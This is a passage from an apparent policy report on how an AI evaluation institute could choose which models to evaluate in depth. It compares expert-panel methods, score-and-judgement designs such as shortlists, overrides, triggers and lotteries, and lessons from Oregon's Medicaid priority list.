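Both studies also asked questions with checkable answers. "Which model most deserves in-depth evaluation?" has no such answer, but a panel can break it into questions that are easier to check, such as how likely a model is to have a certain capability, how likely a three-week test is to detect it, and how likely the developer is to act on the result. An institute would need these estimates to work out the value of a test. The reef study took five weeks by email, but Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could do the same job, which would be fast enough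 for choosing models.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol for groups that must make an overall choice, such as a board deciding whether to buy a company. It works like a structured job interview, in which the interviewer scores each trait before forming an overall view of the candidate.

The group first chooses a handful of topics to assess that matter to the decision. Staff rate each topic using only the evidence on it. In the meeting, members take the topics one at a time, consider each rating individually and then as a group, and accept or change it. They may not comment on the decision as a whole until they have finished every topic, unless they discover something that rules an option out. They see all the ratings side by side only after the last topic, then discuss the overall choice and vote.

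A panel choosing models would agree on every candidate's score for reach, then on every candidate's score for doubt about safeguards, and so on through the criteria. It would debate which models to evaluate in depth only after all the scores were settled. This should stop an alarming demonstration of one model's hacking skills from also raising its score for reach.

The best evidence for the protocol comes from interviews rather than panels. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli Army, Kahneman had interviewers score recruits separately on six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. The interviewers' intuitive rating, made after scoring the traits, was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The MIT Sloan Management Review article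 gives no figures for these comparisons.

The article's evidence for the protocol itself comes from one venture capital firm. Its members said the new routine saved time, and they named several investments where they thought it had led to a distinctly better decision. People who have just adopted a method aren't the best judges of it, and the authors concede that "Quantitative effects will take years to assess."

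They also advise against giving the assessments fixed weights, partly because weights can't account for interactions between criteria. That is true of a weighted sum, but the protocol has people combine the ratings themselves, which Dawes found they do badly. The army result suggests using a formula to add up the scores, alongside an overall judgement made late in the process.

### Whether panellists should see the ranking first

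An institute that already has a scored ranking must decide when to show it to the panel. There are good reasons to show it at the start. The ranking summarises relevant evidence, and Dawes's simple sums were more accurate than the average judge, so panellists who move towards the score may become more accurate. Seeing the ranking early also lets them spot mistakes in it and skip candidates with little chance of selection.

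The case against showing panellists the staff totals is that the panel stops being an independent check. Suppose a panellist would privately rate C at 6.5 and D at 6.6, but sees the staff totals of 6.8 and 6.6 and moves halfway towards them. She now reports 6.65 for C and 6.6 for D, which reverses her preference for D. If the institute then averages her ratings with the staff totals, those totals make up three-quarters of the result instead of half. If all her colleagues do the same, their agreement will seem to confirm the ranking, even though it comes partly from having seen the totals.

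Rowe and Wright (1996) ran an experiment, described in their later chapter, in which some participants revised their forecasts with no feedback, some after seeing the group's average, and some after seeing other people's reasons without the average. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved most. Those who saw the average made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

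A rank shown to panellists resembles the average in this experiment because both are numbers given without reasons. The comparison is inexact, since a weighted sum of evidence may deserve more trust than a group's average guess. Still, the experiment suggests that staff who show panellists a score should also show the reasons for it.

Forming a view first seems to protect people from being swayed later. In the reef study, participants who had already committed to estimates changed a median of only three of their 13 best estimates after seeing everyone else's answers. Hemming and colleagues interpret this as participants anchoring on their first estimates. A panel that commits early may therefore also give too little weight to a good score.

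On balance, panellists should rate the models before they see the ranking, because an institute can correct more easily for panellists who cling to their first view than for panellists who never formed an independent one. Staff could send the panel the evidence on A, C, D and E in random order and without totals. Panellists would rate the models privately, then see the scores and the reasons for them, discuss the differences and rate the models again. If the institute keeps both sets of ratings, it can measure how much the ranking changed them. Panellists would still know from the shortlist that staff thought these models were worth discussing, and the extra round would take more of the specialists' time. If there is time for only one round, staff could show the scores on each criterion, with reasons, and hold back the totals.

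### Specialists and forecasters

Some of the panel's questions concern rare, severe outcomes, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. People disagree about whether forecasters with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects are better judges of these outcomes than subject specialists.

Specialists know how things work. A virologist, for example, can say which step in making a pathogen defeats most amateurs, and therefore what kind of help from a model would matter. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel grew more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. But they also cite evidence that expertise helps more in assessing the present than in predicting change. Wintle and colleagues cite one of the few large, long-running studies of expert judgement,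 in which Philip Tetlock found that how people reasoned mattered for accuracy, but their professional background and status did not.

Specialists and forecasters can't easily prove who is right about rare events. Suppose specialists put the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year and forecasters put it at 0.1%. Ten years without the disaster would favour the forecasters by odds of only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely in that time. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 250 years without the disaster. A forecaster's good record doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from questions whose answers became known. Lorenz and Fritz note that this never happens for many quantities in risk models, such as the chance that an attacker with given skills succeeds against a given target. Specialists face a similar problem because, according to the workshop report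 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

A panel can have specialists set out the steps by which harm would happen and forecasters help put probabilities on them. If the two groups' estimates still differ tenfold, the institute should keep both figures rather than average them. When the specialists' figure would justify an expensive safeguard and the forecasters' figure would not, a test that could show who is right is especially valuable, so the disagreement is itself a reason to evaluate.

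### Language models as panellists

Researchers have begun to replace human panellists with language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much language models add to particular risks, using both a human IDEA panel and a simulated Delphi panel. Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole Delphi process, with one model playing several experts from different backgrounds and the mediator who summarises their answers.

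In an accuracy test, five simulated experts estimated one AI agent's hidden success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks from other agents' results. Across three sets of tasks, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

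Though impressive, these results don't show that simulated deliberation works, because the simulated experts answered only once and saw no feedback. The results also depended on the experts knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Evaluators face the same difficulty with a new frontier model, which has no track record and may surpass every earlier model. The simulated experts were also overconfident, since the ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks.

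Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities and differed most where every panel was least certain. In the ransomware study, the written reasons showed that one large gap came from an ambiguous question. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the simulated panels gave consistent estimates.

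Hemming and colleagues worked hard on their wording, but two of their 14 questions still confused people. An institute could test its questions on a simulated panel first, so that its specialists don't have to argue about what the questions mean. Letting the simulated panel choose what to evaluate would be much riskier. Five personas that run on one model share its training, so they may share its blind spots too, and the model may come from a company whose products are on the list.

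## Ways to combine a score with judgement

An institute with both a ranking and a panel has to decide which to use first, which determines the final selection, and how far the panel may depart from the ranking. There are seven common designs, and they can select different models from the same evidence. To illustrate this, the six invented models are again considered for three places, with total scores of 7.2 for A, 7.0 for B, 6.8 for C, 6.6 for D, 5.6 for E and 3.3 for F. The score alone would select A, B and C.

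Suppose the panellist who knows that a hospital is about to install E also knows that B is only a minor update of a model the institute has already tested. Knowing this, staff would have given E a 4 for reach instead of a 2, and B a 3 for capability jump instead of a 7. Correcting both scores would bring B down to 5.4 and E up to 6.2, which would make A, C and D the top three. But a panel that knew about the hospital would choose E over D, because patients would depend on safeguards that nobody has examined, so its ideal selection would be A, C and E. This example illustrates how each design works, but it can't show which one is usually right.

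### Shortlisting by score

In the simplest design, staff shortlist the models with the highest totals, and the panel chooses freely among them. If the shortlist has room for four, the panel sees A, B, C and D. It selects A, C and D. It would have preferred E to D, but E was not on the shortlist.

The panel can only select models that reach the shortlist, so a worthwhile model's chance of in-depth evaluation is its chance of reaching the shortlist multiplied by its chance of then being selected. If only 60% of worthwhile models reach the shortlist, even a perfect panel will miss the other 40%.

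Using the score to make a shortlist and letting the panel choose from it can work better than using either alone. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a rule that passes its top few items to a person, who picks one. Both rank the items with random errors. In the smallest version, where the rule passes on two of three items, a rule and a person who would each find the best item 67% of the time alone find it 69% of the time together, because the rule sometimes removes an item the person would have wrongly picked.

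That gain depends on the person and the rule making independent errors. If the person takes the rule's order as correct and makes random errors around it, the success rate in the same example falls to 55%. Donahue and colleagues proved that a person who anchors this completely always does worse than the rule alone, however accurate either is. This is another reason for staff to present the shortlist in random order and without totals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has proposed something similar. It would tell its programme staff only whether an application scored in the top quarter, the next quarter or neither (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*).

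Relative accuracy also matters. With three items, the model shows a clear benefit when the person is somewhat more accurate than the rule, but almost none when the rule is more accurate. This is a problem for shortlisting, because Dawes found that simple sums usually beat expert judges. However, his judges worked from the same numbers as the sums, whereas a panel may know things that staff don't. A panel that has only the staff's evidence should probably not change the ranking.

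### How long to make the shortlist

A longer shortlist is more likely to include models that the score ranked too low, but it takes more of the panel's time. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) describes how to find the shortest list expected to contain enough good candidates. If staff have a reliable probability that each model is worth selecting, they can go down the ranking until the probabilities add up to the number of worthwhile models they need. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for D, 0.3 for E and 0.05 for F. The top three would contain 2.2 worthwhile models on average, the top four 2.7 and the top five 3.0, so an institute that wants to find three would shortlist five.

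Staff can also set the length by comparing the cost of missing a worthwhile model with the cost of a wasted review, meaning the time the panel spends on a model that turns out not to deserve a place. If p is the probability that a model is worthwhile, it belongs on the shortlist when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wasted review

If missing a worthwhile model is twice as bad as wasting a review, a model needs a probability above one in three of being worthwhile to make the shortlist, so A, B, C and D qualify. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% and E also qualifies. F would qualify only if a miss were more than 19 times as bad. The required ratio is higher if the panel might fail to recognise a worthwhile model.

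Getting the probabilities is the hard part. Wang and colleagues adjust them using past candidates whose true quality is known, and their guarantee holds on average across many groups of candidates, not for any particular group. An AI evaluation institute will have few past cases and won't know what it would have found in the models it turned down, so it will have to guess. Since an hour of the panel's time uses far fewer resources than weeks of evaluation, the institute should err towards a longer list.

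### Following the score, with a few overrides

Staff could instead select the top three models and let the panel change a limited number of the results, giving reasons each time. If the panel may make one swap, it replaces B with E to get its ideal selection of A, C and E. This is possible because an override can bring in any model on the list. But that uses the panel's only swap, so if it also had doubts about A, it could not replace that model too.

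About half of NIH's institutes and centres used to work in a similar way. Each set a "payline", a cut-off based on reviewers' scores (NIH, 2025, *Implementing a Unified NIH Funding Strategy*). They funded most applications inside the payline and, in special cases, some outside it. Since January 2026, NIH has told them not to rely on paylines, and their directors now weigh the scores and written reviews against priorities and budgets. NIH says paylines sometimes confused applicants, and that the new approach makes it clearer that awards never depended on the score alone. That may be true, but without a payline nobody can count how often directors make exceptions to it.

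An institute should count overrides because limits on them tend to erode. Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report* shows how to count them. Staff at a juvenile intake centre in Kansas completed 830 assessments with a scoring tool for detention decisions, and overrode the result in 70 of them, or 8%. Excluding the 207 cases in which detention was mandatory raises the override rate to 11% overall, and to 18% in July. An institute's override rate should likewise exclude any models that it must test whatever the panel thinks. The institute should also measure overrides against the number of places, not the number of candidates. If three of six models are selected, swapping one changes a third of the selection.

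### Admitting models by score or by trigger

A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that sends a model to in-depth evaluation regardless of its total score. If the trigger is a score of 10 on any criterion, E is selected because of the doubt about its safeguards. The other two places go to A and B, which have the highest totals. B stays in because a trigger can only add models, not remove them.

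Triggers can easily fill every place. If the threshold were 9 instead of 10, A, B and E would all qualify and take all three places. If it were 8, four models would qualify, and somebody would have to choose among them. A trigger also depends on a single score, so one rater's mistake can admit a model or keep it out. For example, E would lose its place if a rater gave it a 9.

Hospitals have compared total scores with triggers, where one high score is enough to escalate care. In a widely used early warning score, nurses give each vital sign 0 to 3 points and escalate care if the total reaches 5 or any single sign scores 3. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, adapted this score for frail older patients. Their initial rule was to escalate if the total reached 4 or any single sign scored 3. They wanted a threshold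 that would catch emergencies without burdening staff with false alarms, and after studying 511 patients, they recommended a total of 5 with no trigger.

Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, conclude instead that single-sign triggers work better than the total score. But they work at a hospital that uses such triggers, and they claim a lower threshold for calling the emergency team as an advantage, though it would normally mean more calls. A study of 1,586 emergency patients, *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, found that neither approach predicted deaths well, though the single-sign rule was most strongly associated with deaths. The hospital evidence doesn't establish whether single-sign triggers or total scores are better.

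The best way to combine a score with judgement depends on how bad it is to miss a worthwhile candidate and how bad it is to evaluate one that isn't worthwhile. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a rule that requires two reviewers to approve a project with a rule that lets either of them approve it. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of worthwhile candidates and 30% of the rest, and they make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, 64% of the worthwhile candidates and 9% of the rest get through. If either can approve, 96% and 51% do. Shortlisting resembles the first rule, since a model needs both a high total score and the panel's support. A trigger resembles the second, since it gives a model another way to be selected.

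The two rules differ only on candidates that one reviewer approves and the other rejects. Let a be the share of candidates that are worthwhile, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a reviewer approves a worthwhile candidate and one of the rest. Letting either reviewer approve is better when

a × cost of a miss × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × cost of a wasted evaluation × p₂(1 − p₂)

If 20% of the candidates are worthwhile, a miss must be more than 5.25 times as bad as a wasted evaluation. This assumes the institute can evaluate every model it approves. If there are only three places, a trigger that admits one model also displaces another, so the bar should be higher.

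### Letting experts score and a formula decide

Experts could independently score the models on each criterion and leave the selection to the formula. This follows Dawes's advice to have people judge the features and to combine their judgements arithmetically. The main weakness is that averaging reduces the weight of what only one expert knows.

Suppose only one of five experts knows about B and E, and gives B a 3 for capability jump and E a 4 for reach. The other four give the same scores as the staff. B's average for capability jump is then 6.2, which lowers its total only to 6.68, still ahead of D's 6.6. E's total rises only to 5.72. The formula selects A, B and C, as it would have without that expert's knowledge.

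The expert could change the result by exaggerating. If she gave B a 1 for capability jump instead of an honest 3, B would fall to 6.52 and D would replace it. With nine experts, even a zero from her wouldn't displace B. Adding experts therefore makes the result harder to manipulate, but it also gives even less weight to an expert's honest private knowledge.

More reviewers also make the scores more consistent. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* describes a trial in which grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the consistency of the scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since all nine reviewers could share the same mistake.

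### Scoring, discussing and scoring again

If the five experts discuss the models and then score them again, everyone learns about B and E. They all give B a 3 for capability jump and E a 4 for reach, so B falls to 5.4 and E rises to 6.2. The formula now selects A, C and D.

This is better than averaging scores from experts who never talk, but it can tempt the experts to adjust scores to get the result they want. They would all prefer E to D, and E is only 0.4 behind. If each of them raised E's reach score from 4 to 6, E's total would rise to 6.8 and it would take D's place. The record would then overstate E's reach, and readers wouldn't know that the experts had overridden the formula. Allowing the experts one open override would remove the temptation to inflate scores.

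The other risk is that people adopt the most persuasive speaker's view when they score again. Comparing the two rounds shows how much the discussion changed the scores, but only a later check on the models could show whether the scores improved.

NIH's reviewers also give overall scores after discussion, but they don't use a formula to combine the criteria. Assigned reviewers score each criterion, and NIH averages the overall scores from all voting reviewers. Reviewers can therefore account for interactions between criteria, such as a hospital relying on untested safeguards, but they have to combine the evidence in their heads.

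### Reserving a place for an expert's choice

An institute could fill two places by rank and let one panellist choose the third alone. Research funders call this a *golden ticket* or wildcard. In the example, the panellist who knows about the hospital uses her ticket on E, so the selection is A, B and E. B stays because a ticket can't remove a model already chosen by rank, and C, which ranked third, loses its place.

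Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions from those they use during or after the discussion. Reviewers who choose early are more independent, but they may waste the ticket on a project that would have succeeded anyway, such as B in the example. Those who choose late can avoid this, but they may lose the confidence to use the ticket when they find that everyone else dislikes the project. To discourage waste, Feliciani suggests asking reviewers to explain why they expect the panel to turn the project down.

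Some evidence suggests that golden tickets change what gets funded. Denmark's Villum Foundation tried them in 2017, along with anonymous applications, according to Science|Business, a research policy news service. A sizeable share of the successful projects there reportedly would not have won funding from a committee that worked by consensus. This doesn't show that the projects were better than those they displaced. Feliciani warns that so few projects are funded this way that it will take many years to collect enough of them for a proper evaluation.

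### Reserving a place for a lottery

The institute could also fill the third place by lottery. Many research funders already use *partial lotteries*, which usually accept the best proposals, reject the worst and choose among the rest with equal chances. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, point out that this creates new sharp cutoffs, where a slightly higher score can move a proposal from no chance to a substantial one. They found, using real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, that changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

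In their alternative, each candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with its score, within the limits of 0% and 100%. A steeper line favours the top scorers more. The table shows each model's chance of selection in an ordinary lottery and in two linear lotteries. In the first linear lottery, only the third place is drawn, and the chance rises by 25 percentage points per point of score. In the second, all three places are drawn, and the chance rises by 50 percentage points per point of score.

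| Model | Equal chances for the third place | Linear chances for the third place | Linear chances for all three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| C | 25% | 45% | 68% |
| D | 25% | 40% | 58% |
| E | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| F | 25% | 0% | 0% |

When only the third place is in the lottery, there is still a sharp cutoff between B, which is certain of a place with a score of 7.0, and C, which isn't with 6.8. Putting all three places in the lottery removes this cutoff. If a rater then gave D one more point for reach, D's chance of a place would rise from 58% to 70%, whereas under a strict ranking the same point would take D from no place to a certain one.

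A lottery doesn't necessarily select better models. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder who can assign probabilities to everything relevant never gains on average by drawing lots, because some fixed choice is always at least as good. They argue for lotteries when a funder has only a range for each candidate and wants to protect itself against the worst case. They also say a lottery should never pick a candidate over one that is clearly better. The equal-chance draw breaks this rule, because F could win even though C and D beat it on every criterion.

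The rule would also exclude E. Under the two sets of weights used earlier, E's total is between 5.6 and 6.1 and D's is between 6.6 and 6.7, so E always scores lower. That is a good reason to exclude E if the ranges capture all the uncertainty. But the score doesn't take the hospital into account, and an institute might reserve a place because its score leaves things out. The institute should therefore decide what the lottery is for. It should draw only between C and D if it wants to settle the close call between them, but from all the models the score rejected, including F, if it wants to find out what the score misses.

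Deciding close calls by lottery can save time, but after its own trials and simulations, the UK Metascience Unit judged that there was too little evidence to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. The case for using a lottery to check the score is stronger, because random draws give a fair sample of the rejected models. If a quarter of those models had a serious problem that an in-depth evaluation would find, there would be only about a 6% chance of finding none in ten random draws. Ten clean results would therefore be good evidence that the true share is less than a quarter, but an institute that made one draw every three months would need two and a half years to collect them.

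### Choosing a design

The table uses the invented example to compare the designs on three tests. The middle column shows whether a panel could control the whole selection without anyone noticing.

| Design | Selection | Can a model that the score misjudges get in? | Can the panel quietly decide everything? | Does it reveal its own mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist by score, panel chooses | A, C, D | Only if it makes the shortlist | Yes, if the shortlist is long | Not about models left off the shortlist |
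| Follow the score, one override | A, C, E | Yes | No, if someone counts overrides | Partly, if the institute sometimes tests models the panel removed |
| Score or trigger | A, B, E | Only with an extreme score | No, unless it also sets the scores | It shows false alarms but not misses |
| Experts score separately, formula decides | A, B, C | Only if enough experts know why | Yes, by shading scores | It shows disagreement between experts |
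| Score, discuss, score again | A, C, D | If discussion raises its score enough | Yes, by shading the second scores | It shows what discussion changed |
| Reserved place, expert's choice | A, B, E | Yes | No, only one place | Slowly |
| Reserved place, lottery | A, B and one other | Yes, by luck | No | Yes, if the draw includes all rejected models |

Shortlisting suits an institute with far more candidates than its panel can discuss, provided the panel knows things that staff don't. A longer shortlist includes more of the models that the score ranks too low, but it also gives the panel more control, so the panel should record why it passed over higher-ranked models. Where developers are likely to challenge decisions and the criteria cover most of what matters, following the score while allowing a few overrides, and counting them, is easier to defend. This approach also limits the damage if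 the panel's judgement is poor.

A trigger is worth having when one feature alone would justify an evaluation, raters can measure that feature reliably, and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. It works best when there is spare evaluation capacity, because otherwise each model it adds displaces another. Separate expert scores are useful when specialists can't meet or when some of them have a stake in the result. If each expert knows something different, letting them talk and score again is worth the time.

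These designs can also be combined. Sah & Stiglitz observe that most organisations mix the two approval rules, and show that a mixture can screen better than either rule alone. An institute that chooses three models every few months could have its experts score the models, discuss them and score them again. It could then follow the resulting ranking, but let the panel make one open override. In every third or fourth round, it could give one place to a model drawn at random from those it would have rejected. The institute would learn more about its score by doing this every round, but that would use a third of its capacity.

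## Procedures in health care, disease control, waste sites and tax

Governments have used most of these designs for decades. Oregon ranked medical treatments with a formula, then let commissioners reorder the list. The World Health Organization (WHO) ranks dangerous microbes but has also reserved a place for a disease that nobody has seen yet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts polluted sites on a national list if they reach a fixed score, and there are two other ways to list a site without that score. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a computer scores tax returns and staff choose among those with high scores, while auditors check other returns at random to keep the scoring accurate.

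### Oregon's first formula

In 1987, Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant that doctors had recommended for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. After a public outcry, legislators wanted a defensible way to decide what to cover (Baker, 1999, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*).

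In 1989 Oregon created a Health Services Commission and told it to rank health services from most to least important. The legislature would set the budget, which determined how far down the list Medicaid would pay, but could not change the order. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the aim was to save money by covering fewer services instead of fewer people. The commission had eleven members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four people representing those who buy or use health care.

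The commission first ranked treatments by what they cost per unit of benefit:

ratio = cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

The treatments with the lowest ratios ranked highest. To calculate the improvement, staff listed the possible outcomes with and without treatment, multiplied the probability of each outcome by its value, and added up the results for each case. They then subtracted the total without treatment from the total with treatment.

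The probabilities came mostly from doctors' experience because, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), there were few conclusive studies of how well treatments worked. For the values, interviewers spoke to 1,001 Oregonians by telephone and asked them to rate 23 health problems and six sets of physical or social limitations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Getting those interviews took about 4,500 calls, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992).

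In Baker's example, a year of chronic pain, stiffness or weakness counts as 0.747 of a healthy year. A $1,000 treatment that removed that pain for ten years would gain 0.253 × 10 = 2.53 healthy years, at about $395 each. The calculated cost of removing an inflamed appendix was $122 per healthy year.

The commission never sent the resulting list to the legislature. Baron and Ubel (2001) recount in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the list ranked dental caps for exposed tooth pulp about the same as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. DiPrete and Coffman add that treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. All the commissioners, doctors or not, thought the order was wrong.

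The formula ranked dental caps close to surgery for ectopic pregnancy because Medicaid could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and the formula put the benefit of 105 caps at nearly that of one life-saving operation. It did not treat a single cap as equal to an operation. David Eddy, a doctor who reviewed Oregon's method in 1991, complained that some critics had ignored cost. He also thought it unfair to reject a ranking merely because it was surprising, since nobody would need the analysis if they already knew the right order.

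### The dispute over what went wrong

David Hadorn, another doctor, argued in 1991 that the principle was at fault. People feel a strong duty to save someone whose life is in danger, even when the same money would bring more total benefit elsewhere. Ethicists call this the *rule of rescue*. If Hadorn was right, people would have rejected the list even if the data had been perfect, because a ranking by cost-effectiveness leaves that duty out.

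Eddy put more of the blame on the execution. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his review, summarises his diagnosis as errors in the cost data, imprecise definitions of health states, and the omission of values such as the rule of rescue. He and Hadorn agreed that the formula left something out, but Eddy thought analysts could add it by asking people how much they valued treatment for others as well as for themselves. Baker doubts that the public could answer such questions, which seem even harder than the ones Oregon asked.

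How a survey asks a question can change the answer. Baron and Ubel describe someone who rates a condition as halfway between death and normal health. Taken literally, that rating makes curing 100 people worth as much as saving 50 lives. Yet the same person might prefer saving 25 lives to curing the 100.

Ratings of minor conditions seem especially unreliable. In an earlier study that Baron and Ubel cite, people gave an average rating of 92 out of 100 to a small hand cyst that hurts mildly about once a month. That rating makes the cyst 8% as bad as death, so curing 13 cysts would count for slightly more than preventing one death. If Oregon's respondents exaggerated minor problems in this way, the formula would have ranked cheap treatments for them far too high.

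*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 1990 list scored −0.08, although it was supposed to measure cost-effectiveness. The 1991 list, which the commission made after abandoning the formula, scored 0.39, and the 1992 and 1993 lists scored 0.25 and 0.24.

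These results support the people who blamed the data. A list with no relation to published cost-effectiveness could not fairly test ranking by cost-effectiveness, and the commissioners' judgement brought the order closer to the research. But the results don't refute Hadorn, because an accurate list might still have offended the public. Published estimates are also an imperfect standard, since there was little good evidence on most treatments.

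Baron and Ubel tested another explanation, that people weigh things differently when they review a finished list. They asked 70 people, recruited online, to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account. They then showed each person a computer ranking based on that person's own ratings and asked which treatments were in the wrong place. Forty-seven people wanted changes. They tended to move up treatments that were expensive or brought a large benefit to each patient, giving cost less weight than they had minutes earlier.

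The effect was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, and the participants were not commissioners, so it can't fully explain what happened in Oregon. But a panel reviewing a ranking of AI models could make the same mistake. Suppose a study of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would take as much specialist time as six shorter reviews. The panel may move the study up because the danger is vivid, and overlook the time it will take. Listing the specialist time next to each candidate may not prevent this, because Baron and Ubel's participants could see the costs too. Naming the six reviews the panel would have to give up might help more.

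Better scoring at the start also helps. Baron and Ubel found that people wanted fewer changes if they had said whether a treatment's benefit was above or below the middle of the scale before giving it a number. An institute could easily ask its raters to do the same.

### Reordering by hand

The commission's second method, in 1991, began with 17 broad categories of care. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who needs it, and how essential it was to basic health care. Commissioners chose their own weights for these three attributes. They compared scores, argued about large differences and could change their minds before staff averaged the weighted totals.

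The first category was treatments that prevent death from a sudden illness and lead to full recovery, so appendectomies ranked at the top. Maternity care came second, fillings for decayed teeth were in the tenth category, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life were in the last. By ordering the categories this way, the commissioners in effect adopted the rule of rescue.

Within most categories, staff ranked treatments by their benefit to the patient without dividing by cost. The commissioners then moved individual treatments that still looked out of place. They called this a test of "reasonableness" and considered factors such as cost, how common a condition was and what would happen if it went untreated. Some of these moves followed a pattern. For example, when treating the severe stage of a disease ranked above preventing it, the commissioners reversed the two. An institute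 that repeatedly makes the same correction should add it to its scoring rule.

Oregon still needed federal permission to use the list. The Department of Health and Human Services refused in August 1992, according to *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, a consumer advocate's letter to Oregon legislators. The department's lawyers feared that the telephone survey reflected prejudice against disabled people. If the public rates life with a disability poorly, a treatment that saves someone's life but leaves them disabled scores lower than one that restores full health.

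DiPrete and Coffman say the department told Oregon to drop the survey and consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners didn't think their method was biased, but they complied. The State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview* records that the department gave permission in March 1993 and that the list took effect in February 1994.

The federal demand for objectivity made the list more subjective, because a formula with only two factors left out most of what the commissioners cared about and they put it back by hand. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* says the commissioners adjusted about 75% of the lines after the computer had sorted them. DiPrete and Coffman acknowledge that these adjustments restored many of the public's values to the list. But observers could no longer see how much weight any of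 those values had.

Something similar could happen to an AI evaluation institute. If lawyers or developers object to a criterion such as how much the staff trust a company's safeguards, the institute might delete it to look impartial. Panellists would still care about safeguards and start overriding the score to account for them. It would be better to keep a contested criterion in the score, where developers can challenge it, than to let it influence decisions unseen.

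### A new formula and far fewer overrides

In 2006 the commission wrote a new formula, which gave more priority to prevention and to managing long-term illness:

total = category weight × sum of impact scores × effectiveness × need for service

The impact scores cover years of healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of the patients. For some categories, they also cover whether early treatment prevents complications. There are now nine categories, weighted from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes almost no difference. The commission published two worked examples.

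| | Schizophrenia | Mild sprain |
|---|---|---|
| Category weight | 75 | 5 |
| Sum of impact scores | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness (0 to 5) | 3 | 2 |
| Need for service (0 to 1) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3,600 | 2 |

The category weights have a large effect. A treatment for a non-fatal condition in the seventh category can score at most 20 × 30 × 5 × 1 = 3,000, so it would always rank below treatment for schizophrenia. Cost, which was half of the original formula, now only breaks ties.

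According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the commissioners changed fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under this formula. This low rate doesn't show how much more accurate the new ranking was than the old one. The commissioners had adopted the category weights after a working group found that they produced a suitable order in most cases, so the formula agreed with their judgement partly because they had fitted it to that judgement. They could have made the same mistakes when adopting the weights and when reviewing the ranking. But the new method was much easier to examine, because anyone could see that prevention had a weight of 95 and argue that it should be lower.

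The new order also made little difference to what Oregon paid for. Schizophrenia moved from line 159 to line 27, but Medicaid covered everything down to about line 500, so patients with schizophrenia had coverage either way. DiPrete and Coffman expected virtually the same services to go unfunded if the budget stayed the same. They also report that funding the covered services cost about 90% as much as funding the whole list, because many expensive treatments ranked high. The federal government was reluctant to let Oregon move the cutoff up the list to cover fewer services when money ran short, so the state had to restrict eligibility and payments to doctors after all.

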